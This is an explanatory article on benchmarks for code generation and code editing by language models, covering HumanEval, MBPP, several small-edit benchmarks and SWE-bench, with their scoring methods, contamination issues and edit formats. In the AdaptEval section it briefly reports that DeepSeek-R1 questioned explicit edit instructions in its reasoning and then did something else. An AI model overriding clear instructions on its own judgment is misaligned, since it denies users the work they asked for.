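# Code-editing and code-generation benchmarks for large language models: what each measures and why editing has fewer

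## What is the difference between generating code and editing it?

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a method for scoring the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text, including source code, to continue a given text) and to track their progress over time. In a code-generation benchmark, the model writes new code from a description, while in a code-editing benchmark it changes existing code.

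### One function, posed twice

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) discusses a small task that works as either generation or editing. The paper uses it as a generation task, in which the model must write a Python function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. The prompt also includes three sample calls with their correct results. Removing "l" from "hello" gives "heo", removing "a" from "abcda" gives "bcd", and removing "P" from "PHP" gives "H".

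Every answer from their best model passed these three checks, and every answer was wrong in the same way. The programs deleted all occurrences of the character. The shortest program with that fault is this one:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    return s.replace(ch, "")
```

None of the three sample strings contains the character more than twice, so the fault never shows.

Now suppose that this function sits in somebody's program, and its owner writes: "remove_Occ strips every l from 'hellolloll'. It should take out only the first one and the last one." That is an editing task. A correct answer keeps the name and the arguments and replaces the body:

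```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    i, j = s.find(ch), s.rfind(ch)
    if i == -1:
        return s
    return s[:i] + s[i+1:j] + s[j+1:]
```

The input now includes code, which supplies part of the specification, because anything an edit request does not mention should normally stay as it was. The owner did not mention empty strings or characters that do not occur in the string. The old function returned the string unchanged in both cases, and other parts of the program may rely on that. The output also differs, since a generated answer is a complete function, while an edit can be a patch that lists only the lines to delete and insert. In a large program, the model may also have to find where to make the change.

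An edit can go wrong in all the ways new code can, and in some others. Suppose the model writes `index` and `rindex` where the version above has `find` and `rfind`, and leaves out the check for -1. The two pairs of commands do the same job, except that `index` and `rindex` stop with an error if the character is missing. The edit fixes the result for "hellolloll", but the code now crashes on an empty string, which it handled before. Programmers call this a regression, meaning that something worked before an edit but not after it. A model can also change more than the owner wanted, or change nothing. Unchanged code still passes every test it passed before, while an empty answer to a generation task passes none.

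Editing benchmarks therefore often use two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and must pass after the edit, like the check that "hellolloll" becomes "helollol". A pass-to-pass test passes on the original code and must still pass after the edit, like the checks on the three sample calls and the empty string. SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real software projects, uses both.

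How much a set of tests can catch depends partly on its coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. The three sample calls run only three of the four lines in the body of the corrected function, because `return s` runs only when the string doesn't contain the character. But tests with high coverage can still miss bugs. The same three calls run all of the faulty one-line version, and it passes.

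### HumanEval and MBPP

The two classic code-generation benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, both date from 2021. By August 2025, papers had cited HumanEval 5,845 times and MBPP 2,142 times, according to *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari et al., 2025).

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python. HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a signature (the line that names the function and its arguments), a docstring (a description in ordinary language, usually with an example or two), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The prompt contains the signature and docstring but not the tests, and the model writes the rest of the function. The problems vary widely in difficulty. Codex succeeded in 90 per cent of its attempts at adding one to every number in a list, but in only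 0.5 per cent of its attempts at undoing a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the set, while GPT-3, the general model that preceded it, solved none.

OpenAI wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to avoid contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It had trained Codex on a large part of the code-sharing site GitHub, where more than ten public repositories hold answers to problems from a single programming-contest site. This protection was temporary because OpenAI then published HumanEval on GitHub, where it could enter later models' training data. Editing benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a widely used version of SWE-bench as "increasingly contaminated".

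Chen and colleagues wrote that real programming involves trying things and fixing bugs. They approximated this by drawing many answers from the model and keeping one that passed. But the model starts each answer afresh from the docstring, so it doesn't have to preserve anything from an earlier answer, which is the main difficulty in editing.

The example above comes from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Austin and colleagues at Google had people with basic Python knowledge write its 974 problems, each with a one-sentence description, a solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes all of its tests in the prompt, but this seems to help very little, since the largest model solved only three fewer problems when given one test instead of three.

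The wording of the problems mattered far more. Some descriptions were vague, such as one about finding the number of squares in a rectangle, so the team checked and edited 426 problems by hand. On a set of 100 problems, the largest model solved 63 per cent in their original form and 79 per cent after editing. The tests also had gaps. When the team wrote harder tests for a sample of 50 problems, the number solved fell from 33 to 29. HumanEval has the same weakness, and *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports scores up to 28.9 per cent lower with additional tests.

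The MBPP paper also includes a small experiment that would now count as editing. A person looked at the model's program and gave short hints in ordinary language, and the model revised its code. After four turns, the success rate had risen from 30 per cent to 65 per cent. Some hints clarified a vague problem and others pointed to a mistake, so the gain reflects both the model's skill at revising code and the benefit of a clearer problem description.

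### Why benchmarks run the code

Before these two papers, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing it with a reference solution. They looked for an exact match or computed BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share. But many different programs can do the same job, and renaming the variables in a correct program lowers its BLEU score without changing what it does. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of right and wrong Codex answers overlapped heavily, and that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Austin and colleagues also found little correlation between BLEU and success on MBPP.

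Text comparison is also misleading for edits. If the correct change touches three lines of a thousand-line file, a model that changes nothing produces a file almost identical to the reference.

Running the code against tests avoids this, and it resembles what programmers do before they accept new code. But somebody has to write the tests and keep unknown programs from doing damage. Chen and colleagues built a sealed environment without open network access for this purpose. The results are also only as reliable as the tests, as the "hello" example shows.

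### The pass@k score

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a right program on one try and a wrong one on the next. The usual score, pass@k, takes this into account. It is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes all tests of a problem. To compute it, draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

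where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k answers from the n, and C(n−c, k) of those picks contain nothing but failures. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking only failures, and subtracting it from one leaves the chance of at least one success. The average over all problems is the benchmark score.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem and three pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five answers, and 21 contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler calculation 1 − 0.7⁵, based on the success rate of 0.3, gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased low, and they drew 200 answers per problem to keep the estimate steady. With fewer than k answers, no unbiased estimate exists, and *human eval*, the marking program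 OpenAI distributes with the benchmark, gives no figure.

The meaning of a pass@k score depends on k. pass@1 is the chance of success for a user who takes the first answer, while pass@100 applies to someone who can try a hundred answers and already has tests to identify a correct one. Codex scored 28.8 per cent on pass@1 and 70.2 per cent on pass@100. A version with extra training on standalone functions reached 77.5 per cent when tests were used to select from a hundred answers, but only 44.5 per cent when the model's own confidence was used instead. The formula isn't specific to new code, so it works for edits too.

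### Where HumanEval stands now

HumanEval no longer separates the best models. In *simple-evals*, a public table that OpenAI stopped updating in July 2025, GPT-4o scores about 90 per cent, GPT-4.1 scores 94.5, and o4-mini at its highest effort setting scores 99.3, which leaves roughly one problem unsolved. HumanEval rankings also no longer match general ability. In the same table, o3 beats o4-mini on tests of broad knowledge and graduate-level science, but its best HumanEval score is 88.4.

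With 164 problems, chance accounts for a good part of such gaps. If the problems are treated as independent draws, two models near 95 per cent have to differ by almost five points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Set-up matters about as much. Sharifloo and colleagues ran six models with one attempt per problem, and GPT-4o failed 25 of the 164, scoring 85 per cent, about five points below OpenAI's own figure. Claude Sonnet 4 failed two. All six models solved 113 of the problems, and all six failed only one. That problem concerns nested brackets in a string, but the models wrote code to check whether the brackets balance, which is a better-known puzzle.

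In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and too close together to tell apart. HumanEval is their opening example. They add that saturation can be good news if the benchmark was valid and the models have really mastered the task. That seems at least partly true of HumanEval. Contamination must account for some of the scores, but leading models no longer have serious trouble writing a short Python function from a clear description.

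The leading laboratories have moved away from HumanEval. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) collects the coding scores that developers publish for their own models, and its entries for Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon contain no HumanEval figure. For Claude Fable 5, it instead lists scores on two editing benchmarks, 95 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 80 per cent on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The missing HumanEval scores do not prove that the benchmark is saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a developer may leave a score out because of cost or marketing. It also notes that frontier reports have dropped older tests of knowledge and mathematics.

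HumanEval and MBPP are still used for models further from the frontier. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) reports scores on both for a long list of models, including more than 93 per cent on each for DeepSeek-V3.2. It also reports HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which keep the same problems but add tests, and on these the same model scores 88.4 and 77.2 per cent. *Think Twice* (2026) uses the "plus" versions to compare small models not yet trained as assistants. One scores 7.9 per cent on HumanEval+ and another 53 per cent, so the old problems still distinguish well between models of that size.

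### The kinds of edit

Generation tasks differ mainly in size and difficulty. Edits also differ in whether and how they should change a program's behaviour, which determines which tests can check them. The table shows the main kinds of edit, using the function from the beginning of this section.

| Kind of edit | Example request | What the tests have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Stop deleting the occurrences in the middle | The failing case now passes and the others still do |
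| New feature | Add an option to ignore capital letters | The option works and old calls give the old results |
| Changed requirement | Remove only the last occurrence | The new results hold, and some old tests no longer apply |
| Optimisation | Make it faster on very long strings | Same results in less time |
| Refactoring | Move the search into a function of its own | Same results |
| Translation | Rewrite it in Java | Same results, from tests in the new language |
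| Adaptation of reused code | Fit a copy into a program that stores text as lists of letters | The tests of the new program pass |

Repair and new features suit the two sorts of test well. Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, has no natural fail-to-pass test, so a model that returns the code untouched passes every test. Testing an optimisation requires measuring how long the code takes to run. When a requirement changes, the benchmark's builder may overlook old tests that contradict it. For example, if the function should now remove only the last occurrence of a letter, "hello" must become "helo", and an old test that still expects "heo" would reject every correct answer.

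There is no standard list of the kinds of code editing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes an in-house test of 30 tasks from the company's engineers that covers new features, bug fixing, refactoring and diagnostics. Diagnostics means finding out what is wrong, which need not involve changing the code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey of the field, puts editing and bug fixing under one heading and gives efficiency and translation their own headings.

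Translation between programming languages is the hardest task to classify as generation or editing. It resembles editing because the model starts from a working program and has to preserve its behaviour. But almost none of the original lines survive, and the old program cannot run the new program's tests, so the criterion that tests fail before the edit and pass after it doesn't apply. Translating a Python function into Java can equally be seen as generation, with the Python function serving as an unusually exact description. Moving a program from an old version of Python to a newer one is much closer to ordinary editing, because most of the lines stay the same.

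## What do benchmarks of small edits ask a model to do?

In the smallest editing benchmarks, each task fits in one function or one file, and the model receives the code it has to change. These benchmarks differ most in how they request the change. Every task in DebugBench is a repair. For CanItEdit, programmers wrote a long and a short version of each task's instruction. EDIT-Bench uses instructions that developers typed while they worked, some as short as "remove".

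### Repairing and reworking puzzle solutions

*DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) starts from correct programs that users had posted on LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. GPT-4 received a working program and a type of bug, such as a missing colon, an undefined variable or a wrong condition, and returned a faulty version. A script then merged some of these into programs with two, three or four bugs, which make up just over half of the 4,253 tasks. The tasks are split almost evenly among C++, Java and Python. The model must return a program that passes all of LeetCode's tests for the puzzle, of which there are at least nine.

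About 79 per cent of GPT-4's faulty programs passed the automatic checks, which required that the program failed at least one test and that no comment revealed the bug.

Tian and colleagues report that GPT-4 repaired 75.0 per cent of the bugs and GPT-3.5 repaired 62.1 per cent. These figures match an average that weights the four main categories of bug equally. Weighting every task equally gives about 71 and 57 per cent, because half of the tasks are in the hardest category, programs with several bugs. Three experienced programmers tried 216 of the tasks, twelve for each type of bug, and fixed 193 (89 per cent). GPT-4 averaged 78 per cent over the same 18 types. The programmers could run the code and step through it, and they took about 20 minutes per bug, while the models took less than ten seconds.

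To limit contamination, the team used only solutions posted since July 2022, after the official September 2021 training cutoff of both OpenAI models. But a new solution may be for an older puzzle, in which case the training data may include other people's solutions to it.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeEditorBench*, used the same trick of inserting bugs and added three other kinds of task. Their 7,961 tasks draw on LeetCode and four existing collections of code, most of it from programming contests. The programs are short, with at most 800 lines and about 1,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). Each kind of task has one fixed instruction, followed by the program and a sample test:

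- Debugging tasks contain between one and four inserted errors.
- Translation tasks ask for the same program in another programming language.
- "Polishing" tasks ask for a program that runs faster or uses less memory.
- "Requirement switching" tasks ask the model to turn the solution of one puzzle into the solution of a related one.

Requirement switching is harder than it sounds. In one task, the model must turn a program that finds the smallest difference between numbers in a search tree (a way of storing sorted data) into one that lists all the elements of two such trees. The prompt contains only sample inputs and outputs for both programs, so the model has to infer what the new program should do before writing it.

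Scores were low across the 19 models that Guo and colleagues tested: 33 per cent of translations passed, 22 per cent of repairs and 11 per cent of requirement switches. GPT-4 reached 46.5, 31.6 and 26.4 per cent respectively. The polishing tasks started from a correct program, so a model could have kept it correct by returning it unchanged. Yet only 37 per cent of the models' answers passed all the tests, and 19 per cent passed and also beat the original on time or memory.

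These results come from a reduced version of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues suspected that models had seen some of the material in training, so they removed the older items from the full set. The next table gives five of the models' scores on both versions, in per cent.

| Model | Debugging, full set | Debugging, filtered | Translation, full set | Translation, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.3 | 31.6 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
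| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.4 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 48.7 | 27.4 | 43.8 | 37.1 |
| Gemini Ultra | 45.9 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 37.8 |
| GLM-4 | 27.1 | 22.0 | 36.5 | 27.8 |

In debugging, all 19 models score 5 to 21 points lower on the filtered set. Contamination would explain this well, because the correct version of each broken program had been on the internet, and a model that remembers it can "repair" the program without finding the bug. Guo and colleagues interpret the largest gaps as a sign of contamination.

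On translation, ten models do worse on the filtered set, eight do better and one stays the same. A remembered solution should help with translation too, so contamination is probably not the only difference between the two sets. The filter may also have changed the mix of easy and hard programs. Still, the drop in debugging is large and consistent enough that the scores on the full set are hard to trust.

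### Instructions written for the benchmark

A fixed instruction can't show whether a model understands what a particular person wants. EditEval, from 2023, has 194 Python tasks, each with its own instruction from a human annotator. One instruction is to add a function called `filter_odd_numbers`. The programs are very short, on average about a fifth as long as those in CanItEdit (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *EDIT-Bench*).

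EditEval comes from the team behind InstructCoder, a model trained to edit code on request. Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *Can It Edit?* that InstructCoder's evaluation is hard to reproduce because it relied on labels from GPT-4 and from people. Their own benchmark, CanItEdit, uses hidden tests instead.

Eight experienced Python programmers wrote CanItEdit's original programs, instructions, tests and reference solutions from scratch. The model must make a correction in 35 of the 105 problems, improve an existing feature in another 35 and change the program to meet a new requirement in the remaining 35. The original programs average 42 lines.

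One CanItEdit problem gives the model a class (a bundle of data and functions) called `C4`, which represents the four rotations that leave a square looking the same. The model has to make it represent `C8`, the group of eight rotations, without being told which places to change. A correct answer renames the class, changes its size from 4 to 8, replaces the list of four angles with eight and updates the description. Most of the benchmark's problems need changes in more than one place. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) puts the number at 142 of 210, counting each problem twice, once for each version of its instruction.

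Each problem has a detailed and a terse instruction, and the same tests check the code written for either. The detailed ones average 82 tokens and resemble a careful specification or a plan drawn up by another model. The terse ones average 36 tokens and are closer to what people type into a chatbot. GPT-4 solved 63.3 per cent of the problems with the detailed instruction and 52.0 per cent with the terse one, while GPT-3.5 solved 48.1 and 42.7 per cent. Across all the models that Cassano and colleagues tested, scores were 8.7 points higher with the detailed instruction. A terse instruction leaves more details open, but the tests still expect particular answers, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models were worse at making the requested edit.

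Training on real edits also helped. The team further trained DeepSeekCoder, an open model with 33 billion parameters, on about 46,000 edits that programmers had saved on GitHub, each with a short message describing the change. Its score with detailed instructions rose from 47.7 to 55.9 per cent, ahead of GPT-3.5.

Aider polyglot is a set of 225 coding exercises in several programming languages. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding assistant Aider, uses it to rank models and publishes the ranking. The exercises come from teaching material, and their instructions are on average more than four times as long as those in CanItEdit. Companies have quoted Aider polyglot scores in model releases as evidence of editing skill.

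How much editing the benchmark involves is debatable. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) describes an earlier, Python-only set of Aider exercises as having two stages, in which the model first writes a solution and then repairs it using test results. The first stage is close to ordinary code generation. The editing consists of repairing the solution and delivering the code as a valid change to an existing file.

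### Changes that developers had already made

Programmers often copy code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and adapt it to their own program. *AdaptEval* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) collects 164 cases of this from GitHub, using Python functions that contain a link to a Stack Overflow page and closely resemble code on that page. Each case pairs the original snippet with the developer's adapted version, which has about three separate changes on average. Typical changes are a new function name, an extra parameter or a different library call.

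The developers had left no instructions for a model to follow, so the team wrote them from the code and its recorded history. One version sums up the task in a sentence, and the other lists each change as a separate step. In the most informative setting, the model also sees the parts of the surrounding project that the finished function uses. The model has to return the complete adapted function.

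The stepwise instructions helped much more than the surrounding code did. Given the surrounding code, GPT-4o solved 20.7 per cent of the tasks from the one-sentence instruction and 59.2 per cent from the list of steps. The average gain from the stepwise instructions was 34.84 percentage points for the six models in the main experiment. Adding the surrounding code usually gave a gain of two to seven points.

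Much of the gain probably comes from information that the short instruction leaves out. The most common change in the benchmark is a new function name (70 of 523 cases), and a test that looks for that name will reject a working function with a different one. An experiment with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, supports this reading. It solved 19.5 per cent of the tasks when given the rest of the file and no instruction, compared with 20.1 per cent when given the one-sentence instruction. Zhang and colleagues explain that the right name or parameters often appear in the file because other code there already uses the function.

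The models also made mistakes when the steps were explicit. One step asked for a method called `adapterLog`, and Llama 3.3 named it `adapt_log`, which follows the usual Python style. DeepSeek-R1 missed 22 changes that GPT-4o made correctly. In 14 of these cases, it questioned the instruction in its written reasoning, once with the remark "maybe the user made a mistake", and then did something else. When models were given the steps and surrounding code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result, at 61.0 per cent.

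### Requests recorded in a code editor

Chi and colleagues collected instructions from people who actually wanted the edit. They built an extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor. A developer highlights some code, types a request and chooses between answers from two models. Participants got free access to the models in return.

The team recorded 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users. They kept the requests about Python and JavaScript and removed near-duplicates, trivial edits and matters of style, which left about 470. They managed to write working tests for just over a hundred of these. GPT-4o then translated the comments in the code so that each problem exists in five human languages, for a total of 540. (The paper lists English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and gives the fifth as Portuguese in some places and Polish in another. The conference abstract, *EditBench*, mentions 545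 problems and seems to describe an earlier version.)

The requests are often short and informal. One reads "do not use R style, use python style", and another is just an error message that the developer pasted in. A third, "remove", comes with a program about graphs, which are networks of points and connections. The developer wanted working versions of the program's two functions for removing points and connections, neither of which works properly. The request could also be read as an order to delete something, but the developer had highlighted nothing to delete, and the model can only find out what was wanted by reading the code.

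Claude Sonnet 4 came first among 40 models with 64.8 per cent, and no other model passed 60. Chi and colleagues found that the problems solved by at most half of the models had instructions nearly five times shorter than those in the benchmark as a whole, while the highlighted code was slightly longer. This fits the results from CanItEdit and AdaptEval, where models also did worse when given less information.

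GPT-5 at its default setting scored 49.3 per cent, below the smaller GPT-5 mini and the older GPT-4o. Chi and colleagues inspected GPT-5's failures and found simple errors, such as wrong indentation and overlooked special cases.

They also tested whether models perform better when given the developer's highlighted text and cursor position. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Code and request only | With highlighted code | With highlighted code and cursor |
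|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 | 53.0 | 56.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 44.8 |
| o3-mini | 60.0 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 56.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 |

Including the highlighted code raises the seven models' average score by 0.7 points, and adding the cursor position then lowers it by 1.4. These figures hardly support Chi and colleagues' claim that the highlighted code is crucial, which they base on its helping five of the seven models. Each problem appears in five languages, so solving one more original problem in all five adds 0.9 points to a model's score. The largest gain from highlighting, 3.5 points, therefore equals fewer than four original problems.

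The prompt with highlighted code also includes an instruction to change only that code. This may lower the score when a good edit needs a change elsewhere, such as an extra import at the top of the file. The experiment can't separate the effect of this instruction from the effect of the highlighting. The clearest result in the table is that GLM-4.6's score fell by almost 12 points when the prompt included the cursor position, which shows how sensitive a score can be to small differences in the prompt.

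Chi and colleagues' public leaderboard had 44 entries in January 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4 still in first place. All were models from 2025 or earlier, so the leaderboard does not show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. Researchers still use the benchmark to test new methods. For example, *SAFEdit* (2026) uses it to examine whether splitting an edit between several cooperating agents makes the result more reliable.

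### The designs compared

| Benchmark | Tasks | Programming languages | Source of the code | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebugBench | 4,253 | C++, Java, Python | LeetCode solutions with bugs added by GPT-4 | The task is always to repair the program |
| CodeEditorBench | 7,961 | C++, Java, Python | LeetCode and four code collections | One fixed text for each of four kinds of task |
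| EditEval | 194 | Python | Annotators | Annotators |
| CanItEdit | 105, each with two instructions | Python | Eight programmers | The same programmers |
| Aider polyglot | 225 | Several | Coding exercises | The text of the exercise |
| AdaptEval | 164 | Python | Stack Overflow answers reused on GitHub | The research team, based on the developer's changes |
| EDIT-Bench | 540, from just over 100 originals | Python, JavaScript | Files that developers were working on | The developers themselves |

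### Rewriting the file or returning only the change

A model can deliver an edit in two main ways. It can rewrite the whole file with the change included, or return only the change for a tool to insert. The choice affects how much text the model has to generate and what mistakes it can make.

In both CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, the model must return the complete code. This is the simplest format for the model, because the answer looks like any other program and the model doesn't have to describe where the change goes. But it has to copy everything else exactly. This adds little work for CanItEdit's 42-line programs, although Cassano and colleagues mention the wasted tokens as a limitation of their study. The files in EDIT-Bench are much longer. In the data from the VS Code extension, the median highlighted passage has 138 tokens, while a whole file typically has about 4,500. A model that rewrites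 the file therefore produces roughly thirty times as much text as the developer highlighted, and any line it changes by accident may break something.

The usual format for the change alone is a diff. For the earlier `remove_Occ` function, the correction looks like this:

```diff
@@ -1,2 +1,5 @@
 def remove_Occ(s, ch):
-    return s.replace(ch, "")
+    i, j = s.find(ch), s.rfind(ch)
+    if i == -1:
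+        return s
+    return s[:i] + s[i+1:j] + s[j+1:]
```

The first line means that two lines, starting at line 1 of the old file, become five lines in the new one. A minus sign marks a line to delete and a plus sign marks a line to insert. The length of a diff depends on the size of the change, so this one would be no longer in a file of a thousand lines. But the model has to get the line numbers and the copied lines right as well as the code. If it miscounts, a strict tool will reject the diff even if the new code is correct.

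Search-and-replace avoids the line numbers. The model quotes a piece of the old code and supplies the text to put in its place. The quotation must match the file exactly and occur there only once. Suppose the line `return s` in the corrected function is to be replaced with an error message for when the character is missing. A search for "return s" finds two matches, because the last line of the function begins with the same characters. The model must therefore also quote the line above the one it wants to replace, to show which match it means. An edit that changes several places, like most of those in CanItEdit, usually needs several replacements, and each one has to match.

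Coding agents handle these problems differently. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, accepts a replacement only if the quoted text occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error message so that the model can try again. Aider supports 13 formats and picks one to suit the model. If it finds no exact match for the quoted text, it looks for a close one, so that a small copying error doesn't ruin the edit. When OpenCode runs a GPT model, it offers a diff-like format instead of its search-and-replace tool.

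A score on a benchmark like Aider polyglot therefore depends partly on how well the format suits the model. An answer may fail because the edit is wrong or because the tool couldn't insert a good one. Answers that give the whole program can also fail because of their format. In CodeEditorBench, 6 per cent of answers didn't compile, and Guo and colleagues attribute some of these failures to their own software, which had to extract the code from answers that also contained explanations.

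Several research groups now study the edit format, often with CanItEdit as one of their tests. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* compares diffs with complete rewrites. In *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), a large model writes a sketch of the edit and a small one applies it to the file, so the large model doesn't have to copy unchanged lines. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* separates finding where to edit from writing the new code. In some of its experiments, the model receives the exact locations of the correct edit and only has to fill them in.

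## How does SWE-bench test changes to a whole repository?

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a whole repository, which is the folder with all the files of a software project, and a bug report or request from one of the project's users. The model has to find where to make the edit. The tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users report bugs and ask for features in posts called issues, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that the project's maintainers accept or reject. An issue and the accepted pull request that resolves it provide nearly everything a benchmark task needs. The issue states the request, the programmer's change is one solution, and the tests submitted with that change can check other solutions.

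### One task from issue to result

The task sphinx-8713 comes from Sphinx, a program that produces software documentation. A user reported that one of its extensions formatted sections headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on. The issue includes the suspected code and examples that reproduce the fault.

A script turned the issue and its pull request into a task. It restored the project to its state just before the fix. The problem description consisted of the issue and any comments posted before the programmer's first commit, because later comments could give the solution away. The pull request's changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the tests, and its other changes became the reference solution.

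Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests in those files before and after applying the reference solution, to sort them into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. They kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test. The average task has nine fail-to-pass tests, and the median task has 51 further tests that check for regressions.

The model receives the issue and the code but not the tests, and produces a patch. The marking program takes a fresh copy of the project, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch doesn't fit the files, the program tries to correct the patch's line numbers before rejecting it. The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores zero.

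One of the models that attempted sphinx-8713 was SWE-Llama, which Jimenez and colleagues had trained on 19,000 issues and pull requests from other projects. It edited the right function, `_parse_other_parameters_section`, but it got the change wrong. The human fix has roughly this shape:

```python
def _parse_other_parameters_section(self, section):
    if self._config.napoleon_use_param:
        ...   # format the section like ordinary parameters
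    else:
        ...   # keep the old format
```

SWE-Llama's patch used the new format without checking the setting. That satisfies the user who complained, but it also changes the documentation of everyone who has the setting off. The patch failed a test that produces documentation with the setting off. The issue didn't mention checking the setting. A careful programmer would have copied the check from the neighbouring function for ordinary parameters, so part of the specification was in the surrounding code.

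The tests can't show whether a patch is well written. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject many patches that pass.

### What a whole repository adds

The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks, filtered from about 90,000 pull requests. The average repository has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The average human fix changes 33 of those lines, spread over three functions and 1.7 files. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the tasks, and Flask, a smaller one, supplies 11.

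No model in 2023 could read a repository of that size in one go, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick files that looked relevant to the issue and put as many into the prompt as would fit. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96 per cent of the tasks. The search was a large part of the problem, because with room for 27,000 tokens it missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens brought in more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22 per cent, apparently because the extra code made the relevant code harder to pick out.

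When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8 per cent of the tasks. It solved 5.9 per cent when the prompt showed only the lines to be edited and the 15 lines on either side. Knowing the location tripled the score, but the model still failed 94 per cent of the tasks, so for the models of 2023, making the right change was harder than finding where to make it.

The edit format caused some of these failures. In the search experiments, only 43 per cent of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the files. When given the right files, the model solved 4.8 per cent of issues by writing patches, but only 2.2 per cent by rewriting whole files. Claude 2's patches that did apply were also short, averaging 20 lines, including unchanged lines quoted for context, compared with 44 for the human fixes to the same issues. They rarely changed more than one file.

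Today a model usually attempts SWE-bench as an agent, repeatedly giving a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The research institute Epoch AI describes a typical set-up, the one it uses for its own tests, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The model has a command line, a text editor and a tool for applying patches. It can search the project for a function name, write a short script that reproduces the bug, and run the existing tests before it submits its answer. It can use up to two million tokens on one task, not counting text it rereads. In CanItEdit or EDIT-Bench, by contrast, the model has to get the edit right without running anything.

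The software that runs this loop and supplies the tools is called a scaffold. It has a large effect on the score, so a SWE-bench result measures the model and scaffold together. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4 solved 2.7 per cent of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks, with an early scaffold based on search, and 28.3 per cent with a later one called CodeR. The effect has not disappeared with better models. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the human-checked subset from 62.3 to 70.2 per cent.

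Agents rarely fail because they edit the wrong file. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to classify failed attempts at a harder benchmark of the same type. Of the 511 failed patches that Claude Opus 4.1 submitted, only 25 edited the wrong file, and about half were in the right place but didn't solve the problem. Length was still an obstacle for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 ran out of room for the text it had read in 171 of the 533 tasks it failed. Success rates also dropped sharply as tasks required changes to more files.

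### SWE-bench Verified

A script can collect tasks with little effort, but it can't check whether an issue contains enough information for a model to pass the tests. In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user points out that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they have missed something. The maintainers decided to phase out the setting, so the hidden test requires a warning with specific wording, which they had agreed on in a discussion that the model never sees.

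OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to remove tasks like this one. The company had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, three to a task. They flagged 38.3 per cent for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject a valid solution. One reviewer's serious objection was enough to exclude a task, and the review excluded 68.3 per cent of them. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

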